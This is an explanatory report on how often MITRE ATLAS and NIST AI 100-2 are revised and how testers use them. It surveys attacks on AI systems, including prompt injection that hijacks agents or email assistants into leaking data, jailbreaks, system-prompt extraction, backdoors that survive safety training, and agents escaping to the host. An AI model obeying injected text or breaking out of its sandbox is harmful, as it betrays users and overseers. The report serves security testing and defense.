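# How often MITRE ATLAS and NIST AI 100-2 are revised, and how far they trail published attacks on AI systems

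## What are MITRE ATLAS and NIST AI 100-2, and what do testers take from them?

MITRE ATLAS and NIST AI 100-2 are public catalogs of attacks on artificial intelligence (AI) systems. ATLAS is an online database published by MITRE, a US non-profit company that runs federally funded research centers. Microsoft helped launch the first version in 2020. NIST AI 100-2 is a report from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Department of Commerce agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. Both are free to read, and nobody has to follow them. People who test AI systems for weaknesses use them as checklists and as a shared vocabulary, so that "evasion" or "data poisoning" means the same thing to the tester, the developer and whoever ordered the test.

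### ATLAS, a database of attacker behavior

ATLAS stands for Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems. In a fact sheet, MITRE (2023) describes it as a "living knowledge base" that draws on observed attacks and on realistic demonstrations by red teams, groups that attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weak points. MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older catalog of ordinary cyberattacks, which began in 2013 as a record of how intruders behave on companies' Windows networks.

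ATLAS takes its basic units from ATT&CK. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* on ATT&CK describes a tactic as the "why" of an attacker's action and a technique as the "how". For example, an intruder may want login credentials (the tactic) and get them by dumping stored passwords from a computer (the technique). A sub-technique is a narrower version of a technique, such as dumping passwords from one particular store in Windows.

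The July 2026 data file of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) has 16 tactics, from Reconnaissance, where the attacker gathers information about the target, to Impact, where the damage happens. Most would be familiar to people who work in computer security. Two are particular to AI: AI Model Access (reaching the model, even if only through a product that contains it) and AI Attack Staging (preparing the attack, for example by training a stand-in model to practise on). *What is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide from the security company Expel, lists 101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques under the tactics as of August 2026.

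Every technique has an identifier, a description, the dates when MITRE drafted and last changed it, and a label for the kinds of system it applies to. The label Predictive AI covers systems that classify or forecast. Generative AI covers systems that produce text, images or other content, and Agentic AI covers systems that also act through tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter. A fourth label, Enterprise, marks steps that belong to ordinary computing, such as logging in with a stolen account.

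Each technique also has a maturity level, which grades the evidence behind it. The lowest is "feasible", which MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines as shown to work in a research or academic setting. "Demonstrated" means there is stronger evidence, and the highest level, "realized", means the technique has been used in actual attacks.

The other main kind of record is the case study, which breaks one incident or demonstration into the techniques the attackers used. One concerns a foreign tax authority's facial-recognition system, where losses exceeded $77 million, according to MITRE's fact sheet. In another, MITRE's own red team tried to make a commercial face-identification service mistake one person for another by physical means. PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures*, a third-party copy of the record, lists ten steps. Several are ordinary computer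 intrusion, such as finding valid accounts, and these alternate with steps aimed at the model. This mixture is the main reason to have a database of attacker behavior, because a tester who looks only at the model will not see how the attacker got to it.

### NIST AI 100-2, a classification of attacks

NIST's report, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, March 2025 edition), has a narrower subject. It covers attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning, but not attacks on the surrounding computers, which it leaves to ordinary cybersecurity. Vassilev and colleagues drew on a literature review, conversations with experts and their own research.

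They sort attacks by five criteria. In one attack, researchers fooled a sign-recognition model by putting black and white stickers on road signs.

- **Type of system.** The sign reader is predictive. NIST's other type is generative, and agents come under it in a short passage of their own.
- **Stage of the life cycle.** The attack took place at deployment, after training had finished. Other attacks interfere with training.
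- **The attacker's goal.** Here it was an integrity violation, meaning that the model gives the answer the attacker wants. The alternatives are to make the system unavailable or to compromise privacy and, for generative systems only, to enable misuse by getting around the restrictions that the owner has placed on the system.
- **The attacker's capabilities.** The researchers controlled the input that the model received. Other attackers control some of the training data, the model's parameters or its source code, or they can only send queries and read the replies.
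- **The attacker's knowledge.** In a white-box attack the attacker knows everything about the model, in a black-box attack little or nothing beyond its replies, and gray-box attacks fall in between. Vassilev and colleagues discuss the stickers among the white-box attacks.

Most attack classes in NIST AI 100-2 have their own number, and the report discusses each class along with the known defenses and where they fail. Its content overlaps with that of ATLAS, but ATLAS is better on the steps an attacker takes before and after touching the model, while NIST AI 100-2 is better on what the attacker has to control and know for the attack to work.

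### The main families of attack

**Evasion** changes the input to a trained model so that the model gives a wrong answer. The road signs are one example, and another is a pair of printed eyeglass frames that makes a facial-recognition system miss the wearer or mistake the wearer for someone else. In image attacks, the change is often too small for a person to notice.

**Poisoning** happens during training. The attacker adds or alters some of the data the model learns from, or tampers with the model directly. Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016, kept learning from the people who talked to it, and in less than 24 hours they corrupted it so badly that Microsoft took it down.

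A **backdoor** is a form of poisoning in which the model behaves normally until a trigger appears. In BadNets, the first published example (2017), researchers added a small patch to some training images and relabeled them as a class of their choice. The trained model then assigned any image with the patch to that class. Backdoors are harder for testers to detect than crude poisoning, which lowers a model's accuracy, because a backdoored model can still score well on clean images.

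**Privacy attacks** extract information about the training data. One example is membership inference, where the attacker works out whether a given person's record was in the training set. If the model was trained on patients with a rare disease, finding that someone's record was included reveals that they have the disease. Models tend to make smaller errors on examples they were trained on, so one common method treats an unusually small error as a sign that the record was included.

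In **model extraction**, the attacker steals a model by sending many queries to a commercial service and using the replies as labels to train a copy. The copy doesn't have to be exact to be useful. Vassilev and colleagues point out that extraction is often a step toward stronger attacks on the original model, which are easier to prepare once the attacker knows its internals.

**Prompt injection** applies to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. These models receive instructions and data through the same channel, as text, and cannot reliably tell them apart. An attacker can therefore write text that the model will follow as an instruction. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. MITRE (2023), in a press release about additions to ATLAS, describes an attack on MathGPT, a service that used the language model GPT-3 to answer mathematics questions. An outsider used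 prompt injection to gain access to the secret key with which the service paid for GPT-3.

In indirect prompt injection, the attacker's text arrives in something the model reads while working, such as a web page or a document, and the victim is often the user. For example, an email assistant could open a stranger's message and follow its instructions to forward other messages to that stranger. Agents make these attacks more dangerous because they can do more than write a misleading reply.

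The table shows where a tester would find each family. The maturity levels are those of the July 2026 data file.

| Family | NIST AI 100-2 | ATLAS | Maturity in ATLAS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evasion | Evasion (NISTAML.022) | Evade AI Model (AML.T0015) | Realized |
| Poisoning | Data Poisoning (NISTAML.013) | Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020) | Realized |
| Backdoor | Backdoor Poisoning (NISTAML.023) | Insert Backdoor Trigger (AML.T0043.004) | Demonstrated |
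| Privacy attack | Membership Inference (NISTAML.033) | Infer Training Data Membership (AML.T0024.000) | Feasible |
| Model extraction | Model Extraction (NISTAML.031) | Extract AI Model (AML.T0024.002) | Realized |
| Direct prompt injection | Prompt Injection (NISTAML.018) | LLM Prompt Injection: Direct (AML.T0051.000) | Realized |
| Indirect prompt injection | Indirect Prompt Injection (NISTAML.015) | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect (AML.T0051.001) | Demonstrated |

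The NIST and ATLAS entries match less closely than they appear to in the table. For example, NIST lists backdoor poisoning under both predictive and generative systems, while ATLAS labels Insert Backdoor Trigger, its entry for activating a backdoor, as predictive only. A tester who filters ATLAS for generative AI would find the poisoning entry, whose description mentions backdoors, but not Insert Backdoor Trigger.

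### From catalog entry to test case

Suppose a team has to test a model that identifies vehicles in aerial images. (The ATLAS entries in this example are real.) The team filters ATLAS for predictive AI and finds Evade AI Model, which describes the outcome to test for, a model that fails to identify its input correctly. That entry links to Craft Adversarial Data, which gives several ways to prepare the altered input, depending on how much access the attacker has. A related entry, Physical Environment Access, adds that an attacker can alter the scene instead of the digital image.

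This is still too vague to run, but NIST's five lines help make it specific. The team might decide that the attacker wants an integrity violation, can change a vehicle's appearance, and knows nothing about the model except its replies. In the test case, this attacker would alter the vehicle's surface so that the model misses it, and the team would compare the detection rate for altered vehicles with the rate for the same vehicles unaltered. The team would repeat the comparison at different distances and angles and in different light, because Vassilev and colleagues list these among the real-world distortions that a physical attack has to survive.

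The catalogs don't specify how large a drop in detection counts as a failure. NIST AI 100-2 recommends no level of acceptable risk, on the ground that it depends too much on the use, so whoever orders the test has to set the threshold.

Some of this work is now partly automatic. In 2023 MITRE's team released add-ons that put ATLAS techniques into CALDERA, a program that imitates attackers. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes newer scripted scenarios, the first of which include prompt injection against an organization's chatbot. Automation saves labor but ties the test more closely to the catalog, because such a program runs only the techniques that someone has already written into it.

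The same procedure explains how an attack can be missing from a test without anyone deciding to leave it out. On July 31, 2026, MITRE drafted an entry called Modify Prompt Construction Logic. It covers tampering with the templates and settings that assemble the text a language model receives, which some file formats package with the model. A team that was checking a downloaded model, using a plan based on a spring 2026 version of ATLAS, would have found separate entries for altered weights (the numbers a model learns in training), altered architecture and embedded malware, but none for altered templates. Checking the weights would not have revealed the attack either, because it doesn't change them.

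A good team might have thought of it anyway. Vassilev and colleagues say their survey is not exhaustive and offer their terms as a starting point, so testers can add attacks of their own. Broad entries also cover many new attacks. A new sticker pattern is still evasion, so it falls within a plan that tests for evasion, even if the plan doesn't list that pattern. But a plan that includes evasion may still not test it hard. Vassilev and colleagues cite Tramèr and others, who got past 13 published defenses by designing attacks to suit each one, and who argue that running well-known attacks against a new defense is not enough.

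The more serious gap concerns a new attack class, meaning an attack whose mechanism differs enough from known ones to need its own test. A team that works down the list depends on its edition, or dated version, of the catalog to include such an attack. This raises two questions. How long does a new attack class take to get from its first public description to the first edition that names it (the entry delay)? And when a test plan, the document that sets which attacks a system will face, is based on an older edition, which attacks does it leave untested?

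## When has ATLAS been revised, and what did each release add?

MITRE released new versions of ATLAS in 12 different months between January 2023 and October 2025, or about once every three months. The gaps ranged from one month to seven. MITRE has since moved to a monthly schedule, but only two releases are known for the five months from May to September 2026.

The catalog has also grown faster. It had 91 techniques and sub-techniques in October 2024, 112 in September 2025 and, by Expel's count, 178 by August 2026. It gained 66 entries in the second eleven months, about three times the 21 it gained in the first.

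### The releases

ATLAS began in October 2020 as a chart of attack techniques called the Adversarial ML (machine learning) Threat Matrix. The ATLAS website followed in June 2021. According to MITRE's *June 2021* (2021), the data then had 16 tactics, 30 techniques, 17 sub-techniques and 13 case studies. MITRE's *October 2021* (2021) records two more case studies and no new techniques.

The table below starts in January 2023. The months up to October 2025 come from an archived copy of MITRE's updates page, which gives no days, so the time between two releases could be almost a month longer or shorter than it looks. The later rows come from data files, a MITRE blog post and other companies' pages. The counts come only from MITRE's data or release notes, in some cases through third parties that read the files, and a dash marks a missing count. An asterisk marks an inference from the dates in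 MITRE's files or from a neighboring release.

| Release | Months since previous known release | Data version | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies | Main changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2023 | 3 | – | 12* | – | – | – | – | Unclear |
| February 2023 | 1 | – | 12* | – | – | – | – | Unclear |
| April 2023 | 2 | – | 12* | – | – | – | – | First mitigations* |
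| October 2023 | 6 | – | 14* | – | – | – | – | Generative AI update |
| January 2024 | 3 | – | 14* | – | – | – | – | Unclear |
| March 2024 | 2 | – | 14* | – | – | – | – | Unclear |
| October 2024 | 7 | 4.7.0 | 14 | 52 | 39 | 26 | – | Unclear |
| March 2025 | 5 | – | – | – | – | – | – | Unclear |
| April 2025 | 1 | – | – | – | – | – | – | "ML" becomes "AI"* |
| August 2025 | 4 | – | 15* | 59* | 38* | 26* | 32* | Unclear |
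| September 2025 | 1 | 5.0.0 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 | Attacks on agents; maturity levels |
| October 2025 | 1 | – | – | – | – | – | – | Probably small* |
| November 2025 | 1 | 5.1.0 | 16* | – | – | – | – | Lateral Movement tactic* |
| February 2026 | up to 3 | 5.4.0 | 16* | – | – | – | – | More attacks on agents |
| April 2026 | up to 2 | – | 16* | – | – | – | – | End of a contribution project |
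| May 2026 | 1 | 2026.05 | 16 | 101 | – | – | – | Dated version number |
| July 2026 | up to 2 | 2026.07 | 16 | – | – | – | – | At least one entry renamed |

ATLAS probably added mitigations, its entries on defenses, in April 2023. MITRE gives April 12, 2023 as the drafting date for the first one listed, and neither of the 2021 notes includes a count of them.

### How long were the gaps?

ATLAS had 12 releases from January 2023 to October 2025. The median gap between them was two months, which is misleading because three long gaps (April to October 2023, March to October 2024, and October 2024 to March 2025) took up 18 of the 33 months.

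If a researcher publishes a new attack at a random moment in those 33 months and MITRE is ready to list it immediately, the average wait for the next release is about 2.2 months, compared with half a month if releases are monthly. This average is the sum of the squared gaps between releases divided by twice their total (147/66), because a random moment is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one.

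So the release schedule alone accounts for a delay of roughly two months on average and seven at worst. These figures are slight underestimates, since some releases may have added no attacks. Any much longer delay must have other causes, such as the time MITRE takes to notice an attack, decide that it belongs in ATLAS and write the entry.

### October 2023: generative AI

MITRE and Microsoft announced the generative AI update on November 6, 2023, though the updates page lists it under October and the two tactics it added have a creation date of October 25. The update focused on systems built on large language models, such as ChatGPT and Google's Bard.

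Inside Cybersecurity reported that MITRE highlighted three case studies from 2023. One covered the attack on the MathGPT service. Another, according to ExecutiveBiz, covered a privacy leak through a ChatGPT plugin, an add-on that lets the chatbot use an outside service. MITRE based new techniques on these incidents.

The full list of new techniques is harder to reconstruct. dogesec, a threat-intelligence group, ran queries on MITRE's data for October 2024 and printed the names of all the techniques. Seven have "LLM" in the name:

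- LLM Prompt Injection
- LLM Plugin Compromise, where the attacker gets at the services a model can use
- LLM Jailbreak, getting around the owner's restrictions
- LLM Meta Prompt Extraction, getting the model to reveal its hidden instructions
- LLM Data Leakage
- LLM Prompt Self-Replication, where injected text makes the model copy it onward
- Discover LLM Hallucinations, finding things that the model makes up

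The first three were almost certainly added in October 2023. The list is roughly in order of age toward the end, and they come just before Unsecured Credentials, the natural first technique for Credential Access, one of the two tactics added that month. LLM Meta Prompt Extraction and LLM Data Leakage come just after Unsecured Credentials and are probably from the same release. The last two are further down, among six techniques that were probably added in 2024.

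The other tactic added was Privilege Escalation, where an attacker who is already inside a system gains more control over it. Both tactics had been in ATLAS at its 2021 launch, when 14 of its 16 tactics came straight from ATT&CK. In January 2022 MITRE drafted its own versions of ten of those 14 and seems to have dropped the other four, which left 12 tactics. It has since brought back all four: these two in October 2023, Command and Control during 2025, and Lateral Movement in November 2025.

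ATLAS therefore has the same 16 tactics today as at launch. The number rose after 2022 because MITRE decided that ordinary intrusion steps were relevant to AI systems after all, not because attackers had found new goals. Some of the growth in techniques probably has the same cause, since the list also includes phishing and stolen accounts.

### October 2024 to September 2025: agents

Version 5.0.0, from September 2025, is the only release since 2023 for which MITRE's full notes are in the archived copy. It added seven techniques and eight sub-techniques. Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, helped develop them.

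Most of these techniques concern the information an agent uses and the actions it can take. In AI Agent Context Poisoning, the attacker plants text in the context that an agent carries from one step to the next. One sub-technique covers the agent's long-term memory and another covers a single conversation. Several entries cover the agent's configuration, which an attacker might read to identify the agent's tools, search for passwords, or change.

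Other additions deal with data. Many AI products search a store of documents before they answer, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In RAG Credential Harvesting, the attacker searches that store for passwords. In Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation, the attacker makes the agent send data out using its own tools, for example by email. The last addition, a sub-technique of prompt injection called Triggered, covers injected instructions that take effect only when a later event sets them off.

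The release also added the maturity levels and one user-submitted case study. ATLAS then had 26 mitigations, the same number as in October 2024, although it had gained 21 attack entries over those eleven months.

These notes list no removals, so subtracting the September additions leaves an estimated 59 techniques and 38 sub-techniques in August 2025. That is seven more techniques but one fewer sub-technique than in October 2024. So at least one of the three releases from March to August 2025 added techniques, and MITRE must have removed, merged or promoted at least one sub-technique in those releases.

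The April 2025 release was at least partly a renaming. In MITRE's July 2026 file, 11 of the 16 tactics were last changed on April 9, 2025, which fits the switch from "ML" to "AI" described below. The October 2025 release is the most likely to have made only corrections. If the September data was version 5.0.0 and the November data was 5.1.0, a release between them could have changed only the last digit of the version number.

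According to the created-date in its files, MITRE drafted the Command and Control tactic, which covers how an attacker communicates with a system after breaking in, on April 11, 2024. But the tactic isn't among the 14 in dogesec's list for October 2024. The earliest release that could have included it is March 2025, eleven months after the drafting. Measuring the delay to the created-date instead of the release date would therefore give a figure at least eleven months too short.

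### November 2025 to July 2026

The entry for Lateral Movement, where an attacker moves from one part of a system to another, has a creation date of October 27, 2025, and MITRE last changed it on November 5. Ecosyste.ms' *mitre-atlas/atlas-data*, an automatic record of the repository where MITRE keeps the data, shows an upload on November 7. Based on these dates, MITRE probably released the entry in November. The entry describes agents as attractive targets because they often have more permissions than an ordinary user account.

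Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* calls the November release version 5.1.0 and dates version 5.4.0 to February 2026. The releases between them are less clear. Zenity (2026) describes contributing to the first update of 2026, which included attacks on agentic browsers, web browsers in which an AI agent reads pages and acts for the user. AI Era's *MITRE ATLAS* lists Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool and Escape to Host as additions in version 5.4.0. In Escape to Host, the attacker breaks out of a sealed-off environment into the computer that runs it.

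The table leaves out the published technique counts for these versions because they conflict. Vectra AI gives 84 techniques for version 5.1.0, and AI Era gives the same number for 5.4.0, but Vectra AI says 5.4.0 brought further additions. At least one of the two sources must be wrong, and I don't have a more reliable count.

The April 2026 release ended a phase of Secure AI, a project in which companies contribute to ATLAS. Cunningham and Dotter credit the project with more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 mitigations and more than 20 case studies. MITRE set up the project in 2024, so those totals cover several releases and can't be used to work out what the April release added.

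The next firm count, for May 2026, is 101 techniques, from AICSR's *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), a third-party summary of the 2026.05 file. This count must exclude sub-techniques, because techniques and sub-techniques together already totaled 112 in September 2025. ATLAS therefore gained 35 techniques in eight months, an increase of about half.

The July release is harder to assess because the header of the 2026.07 file has the same modification date as the May file, May 27, although at least one entry's name changed. AML.T0020 was Poison Training Data in May and is Training Data Poisoning in July. MITRE drafted Modify Prompt Construction Logic, the entry on tampered prompt templates, on July 31. If that entry came with the July file, the file appeared that day at the earliest.

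Expel's August count was 101 techniques, the same as in May. Any additions over the summer were therefore probably sub-techniques, unless MITRE removed as many techniques as it added.

### Has MITRE kept to the monthly schedule?

Cunningham and Dotter wrote on May 6, 2026 that the ATLAS team had moved to monthly releases, but did not say when the change happened. ATT&CK, by comparison, has a main release every April and October, according to MITRE's *Version History*.

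The release record for the winter of 2025–26 is consistent with a monthly schedule. ATLAS had releases in September, October and November, and the jump from version 5.1.0 in November to 5.4.0 in February would allow for one version in December and one in January. The only evidence for March is a later Ecosyste.ms record of an upload to the repository on March 31, which could have been a March release or preparation for one in April.

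ATLAS had releases in April, May and July 2026. There was apparently no June release, since no file numbered 2026.06 has surfaced. AICSR was still copying the May file on June 23, but this is weak evidence that June had no release, because AICSR had requested that file by name. Nothing newer than the July release has surfaced as of early October.

On the available evidence, the monthly schedule held at best until May and then slipped, although MITRE may have published files for June, August or September that are hard to find. A team checking whether its plan is out of date should look for a new file rather than assume one comes out each month.

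### What the version numbers mean

A version number in an old test plan can be ambiguous because MITRE numbered the ATLAS website and data separately. In September 2025, the website was at version 4.6.0 and the data at 5.0.0. The data had already reached 4.7.0 by October 2024, so "ATLAS 4.6.0" in a plan could refer to either the September 2025 website or data from before October 2024. The two would differ by at least the 15 entries on agents.

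A bigger jump in version number doesn't mean a release added more attacks. Version 5.0.0 coincided with a new field in the data file, the maturity level, and MITRE seems to have used the first digit for format changes. Versions 5.1.0 to 5.4.0 look minor, but they fall in the period when ATLAS grew fastest.

The July 2026 ATLAS file has a date-based version number for its content, 2026.07, and a separate version number for its format, 6.0.0. ATLAS switched to this scheme in April or May 2026. The repository's instructions still described the old one at the start of April.

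Under that arrangement, all the data was in one file called ATLAS.yaml, and each release replaced the last. A plan that cited only the file's name didn't identify an edition, although the repository kept older versions under 29 tags (labels for particular states of the data). The new files have the date in their names, but they also have a different structure, so a program written to read the old file will fail on the new ones until someone rewrites it. A team with automated tests may put off the rewrite and stay on the older edition for longer than it intended.

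### Tracing an old plan through changed names

Many entries have changed names since October 2024. The table gives some examples.

| Name in October 2024 | Later name | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ML Attack Staging | AI Attack Staging | Wording |
| Evade ML Model | Evade AI Model | Wording |
| Poison Training Data | Training Data Poisoning | Wording |
| Search for Victim's Publicly Available Research Materials | Search Open Technical Databases | Slightly broader |
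| Backdoor ML Model | Manipulate AI Model (probable successor) | Broader |
| LLM Plugin Compromise | AI Agent Tool Invocation | Broader |

A technique's identifier is more reliable than its name for finding it in later releases. In October 2024, the name of AML.T0000 referred to searching for a victim's research materials, and it is now Search Open Technical Databases. The description has expanded slightly to include technical documentation as well as research, but a team that recorded the identifier would still find the right entry.

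Identifiers can change too. A sub-technique's identifier contains the number of its parent technique, so it has to change if MITRE moves or promotes the entry. The long codes that software uses to track entries are even less dependable. In the October 2024 data that dogesec queried, which was in a format for exchanging threat data, AML.T0000 has a different code than in MITRE's July 2026 file.

Changes from "ML" to "AI" are mostly harmless because the attack is the same, but they can cause a text search to miss entries. MITRE also didn't catch every instance. The July 2026 description of the Persistence tactic, for example, still refers to "modified ML artifacts".

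The broader entries are more of a problem for an old plan. A team that tested for LLM Plugin Compromise in 2024 would have looked at a chatbot's add-ons. The same entry now covers any tool that an agent can call, which might include a code interpreter or a company's internal database. If the team only updates the name in its plan, the plan will appear to cover agent tools that nobody has tested. Backdoor ML Model raises the same issue, because a backdoor is only one way to manipulate a model.

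The labels for kinds of system are also recent. In the October 2024 data, the techniques that dogesec printed in full all have the same label, "ATLAS", instead of today's four. A team working from that edition couldn't filter for predictive systems and had to choose the relevant techniques by hand. If its plan leaves out a technique that was already in the catalog, only the team's notes will show whether it judged the technique irrelevant or overlooked it.

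## When has NIST AI 100-2 been revised, and what did each edition add?

NIST revises AI 100-2 much less often than MITRE updates ATLAS. It has published two final editions, in January 2024 and March 2025, after public drafts in 2019 and 2023. The biggest change came between the 2023 draft and the January 2024 edition, which added a chapter on generative AI that covers indirect prompt injection. The 2025 edition expanded that chapter, numbered the attacks and added a short section on agents. The list of attacks on predictive AI has hardly changed since the 2023 draft.

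### Dates and gaps

| Date | Version | Months since previous version | Main change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 30, 2019 | Draft NISTIR 8269 | – | First taxonomy |
| March 8, 2023 | Draft of AI 100-2 E2023 | 40 | New document and new taxonomy |
| January 4, 2024 | Final AI 100-2 E2023 | 10 | Chapter on generative AI |
| March 24, 2025 | AI 100-2 E2025 | 15 | Numbered index, section on agents |
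| April 1, 2025 | Corrected file of E2025 | Less than 1 | Author affiliations, descriptions of figures |

NIST (2019) released the first draft under a different number, NISTIR 8269, and took comments until January 30, 2020. That draft sorted the field into attacks, defenses and consequences. NCCoE, the NIST center that released it, was still reviewing the comments in December 2020. NIST never finalized the draft and withdrew it on March 8, 2023, when the draft of AI 100-2 replaced it. The first final edition, of AI 100-2, came out in January 2024, more than four years after the first draft.

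NIST finalized the 2023 draft faster. It took comments for almost seven months, until September 30, and published the final edition about three months later.

The two final editions are nearly 15 months apart. The same calculation as for ATLAS gives an average wait of about seven months for a new attack, more than three times the ATLAS figure. The real wait was probably longer, because the writing has to be finished before NIST can publish. In the 2025 edition, Vassilev and colleagues give a count of research papers as of July 2024, eight months before the release. This suggests that parts of the text were already several months old, though they may have kept adding attacks after July.

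As of early October 2026, the 2025 edition is more than 18 months old, which is longer than the gap between the two final editions.

The edition names can also be misleading. The final version of E2023 came out in 2024, and the draft has the same number with "ipd" (initial public draft) added at the end. A test plan that cites only "NIST AI 100-2 E2023" could refer to either version, unless it dates from before January 2024, when only the draft existed. The difference matters a lot to a team testing a chatbot, because the draft has no chapter on generative AI.

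### The versions side by side

The table compares the three versions of AI 100-2. The page counts come from the contents lists.

| Subject | March 2023 draft | January 2024 final | March 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predictive AI | 14 named attacks, for all types of AI | 13 of the same 14 | The same 13 |
| Generative AI | A section on chatbots, just over a page | 15-page chapter | 21-page chapter |
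| Attacker's goals | Availability, integrity, privacy | Abuse added, for generative AI | Abuse becomes misuse |
| Direct prompt injection | A brief mention | Own section | Own section, under a broader heading |
| Indirect prompt injection | No section | Own section, four goals | Own section, three goals |
| Supply chain | Brief mentions | Malicious model files, poisoning | Data poisoning, model poisoning |
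| Agents | No section | One item in a list | Two-paragraph section |
| Attack numbers | None | None | 23 in the index |

### Predictive AI

The March 2023 draft, by Vassilev and colleagues, used one taxonomy for all AI systems. Its diagram named 14 attacks, some of them closely related, such as evasion and black-box evasion. Both later editions list 13 of these under the same names in the part on predictive AI. The remaining attack was memorization, in which an attacker gets a generative model to reproduce its training data. The January 2024 edition moved it to a new chapter on generative AI and renamed it data extraction.

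The 2025 index adds one entry for predictive AI, model poisoning through the supply chain, which the draft had already mentioned in its text. The 2025 edition also adds sections on real-world evasion and poisoning. The predictive AI chapter grew from 29 pages to 30. Cisco, which employs two of the authors, says the goal was to keep this part accurate while expanding the part on generative AI.

The list can stay the same while research on these attacks continues, because new variants of a listed attack don't add entries.

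In January 2024, Vassilev and colleagues also specified that attacks on images include attacks on lidar, synthetic aperture radar, infrared and hyperspectral imaging, none of which the draft had mentioned in discussing images. The taxonomy already applied to every kind of data, so this didn't add an attack. But it may matter to military testers, because it gives a team with a radar system a clearer reason to test for evasion.

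Evasion attacks on generative AI are harder to find in the March 2025 edition than in the January 2024 edition. The 2024 edition lists evasion among the attacks on predictive AI that also apply to generative AI. The 2025 edition omits it from the equivalent sentence, and its index has no evasion entry under generative AI. NIST's web page announcing the 2025 edition still lists evasion for both types of AI.

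Vassilev and colleagues may think that prompt attacks have taken the place of evasion attacks, since they describe some prompt attacks as similar to evasion attacks on predictive models. But a team testing a model that answers questions about photographs could overlook altered photographs if it read only the generative half of the index. Vassilev and colleagues warn in the discussion chapter that altering one kind of input can be enough to fool a model that takes several.

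### Generative AI and the attacker's goals

In the chatbot section near the end of the draft, Vassilev and colleagues mention prompt injection as a recent and effective way to make a chatbot misbehave. They don't distinguish direct from indirect prompt injection, and neither form is in their diagram. They also note that a hijacked conversation could cause kinds of harm that their taxonomy didn't cover.

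The final edition split the taxonomy into predictive and generative AI and added a fourth possible goal for attackers of generative AI, abuse. Abuse meant using a system for the attacker's own purposes, such as producing hate speech or malicious code.

The March 2025 edition of NIST AI 100-2 renamed the attacker goal of abuse to "misuse" and narrowed it to getting around the owner's technical restrictions. Writing scam emails with a model that has no restrictions would arguably be abuse under the 2024 definition, but it isn't misuse under the 2025 one. The newer definition is easier to test against, because a tester can check whether a particular restriction holds.

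In its post about the 2025 edition, Cisco describes misuse as repurposing a model's capabilities for malicious ends, which is closer to the old definition. Anyone writing a plan to test for misuse should therefore specify which definition they are using.

### Direct prompt injection

Most of the new pages in the generative chapter went to its introduction and to attacks by the user, each of which grew from about four pages to seven. (Page counts are a crude measure, and some of the extra space in the introduction went to diagrams.)

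The January 2024 edition listed attacks by the user under the heading Direct Prompt Injection. The March 2025 edition changed the heading to Direct Prompting Attacks, which covers any attack where the attacker is the system's main user. Direct prompt injection now refers only to cases where the user's text comes after instructions that the model should trust more, such as those from the application's developer. The index still uses Prompt Injection for the whole group, so a plan that uses the index's name will sound narrower than the attacks it refers to.

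Vassilev and colleagues also added several attacks to the 2025 edition. In one, the attacker gets past a model's safeguards gradually, over a series of messages that look harmless. In another, fine-tuning circumvention, someone who can retrain the model removes its tendency to refuse harmful requests. A tester who only sends prompts to the finished model won't find this weakness, because the attack happens during retraining. The edition also extended its coverage of model extraction to commercial language models, after researchers used queries to work out some hidden details of their internal structure.

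### Indirect prompt injection

The edition published in January 2024 gave indirect prompt injection its own section. Vassilev and colleagues sorted these attacks by the attacker's goal: making the system unavailable, corrupting its answers, stealing private information, or abuse. Most of the examples came from one paper by Greshake and others.

The March 2025 edition cut the section from about six pages to four and removed the abuse heading, but kept most of the attacks listed there. For example, messages that make an email assistant send copies of themselves to other people are now under integrity. The edition also merged some techniques, so making a model return an empty answer and garbling its output are now both examples of disruptive output formatting.

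The revision also added attacks, though it has fewer pages. The most important is probably knowledge base poisoning, where the attacker plants a document in the store that a RAG system searches. The revision also describes automated methods for producing injections that still work after the system has split and filtered the text.

For defense against prompt injection, the January 2024 edition of NIST AI 100-2 concentrated on training the model, filtering what it reads and detecting attacks. The March 2025 edition kept versions of these and added that designers can assume some injections will succeed and limit the damage, for example by using several models with different permissions. Testers of a system designed this way need to find out what an attacker can reach after an injection works, as well as how often injections work.

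### Supply chains

The March 2023 draft mentions supply chains only briefly, mainly to warn that a supplier's model could contain malicious code. The January 2024 edition added a section on them, which starts with model files that run an attacker's code when someone opens them. The section also covers training datasets that link to web content, which an attacker can replace by buying an expired domain.

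The 2025 section no longer covers malicious files. Vassilev and colleagues limit it to attacks on machine learning itself, which excludes code hidden in a file, though they still recommend scanning model files for vulnerabilities. A team that switched from the 2024 edition and rebuilt its tests from the 2025 headings could drop a useful test. This is less likely if the team also uses ATLAS, which has an entry for malware embedded in models.

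In its place, NIST AI 100-2 expanded its coverage of poisoned models. Developers often build on a model from another company, and that model may contain a backdoor. Researchers have found backdoors that survive both fine-tuning and additional safety training, so developers can't assume that their own training has removed them.

The 2025 edition's additions on supply chain attacks were mostly evidence about persistent backdoors and a category for these attacks in the index. The January 2024 section already included data poisoning and model poisoning, so Cisco overstates the change when it refers to an "entirely new arsenal" of supply chain attacks in the 2025 edition.

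### Agents

The January 2024 edition of NIST AI 100-2 covered agents and plugins together in one item of a list of common practices behind attacks on language models. The item explains how a model's output can trigger other software, but it doesn't describe an attack on an agent.

In the March 2025 edition, the item included a warning that hostile text could hijack an agent, and there was a new, separate section called Security of Agents. According to that section, an agent inherits the weaknesses of the model inside it, and its tools make the consequences worse because an attacker who controls the agent may be able to run code or steal data. The section describes research on agent security as still in its early stages. The next section lists AgentDojo, a set of tests in which a tool returns data designed to hijack the agent.

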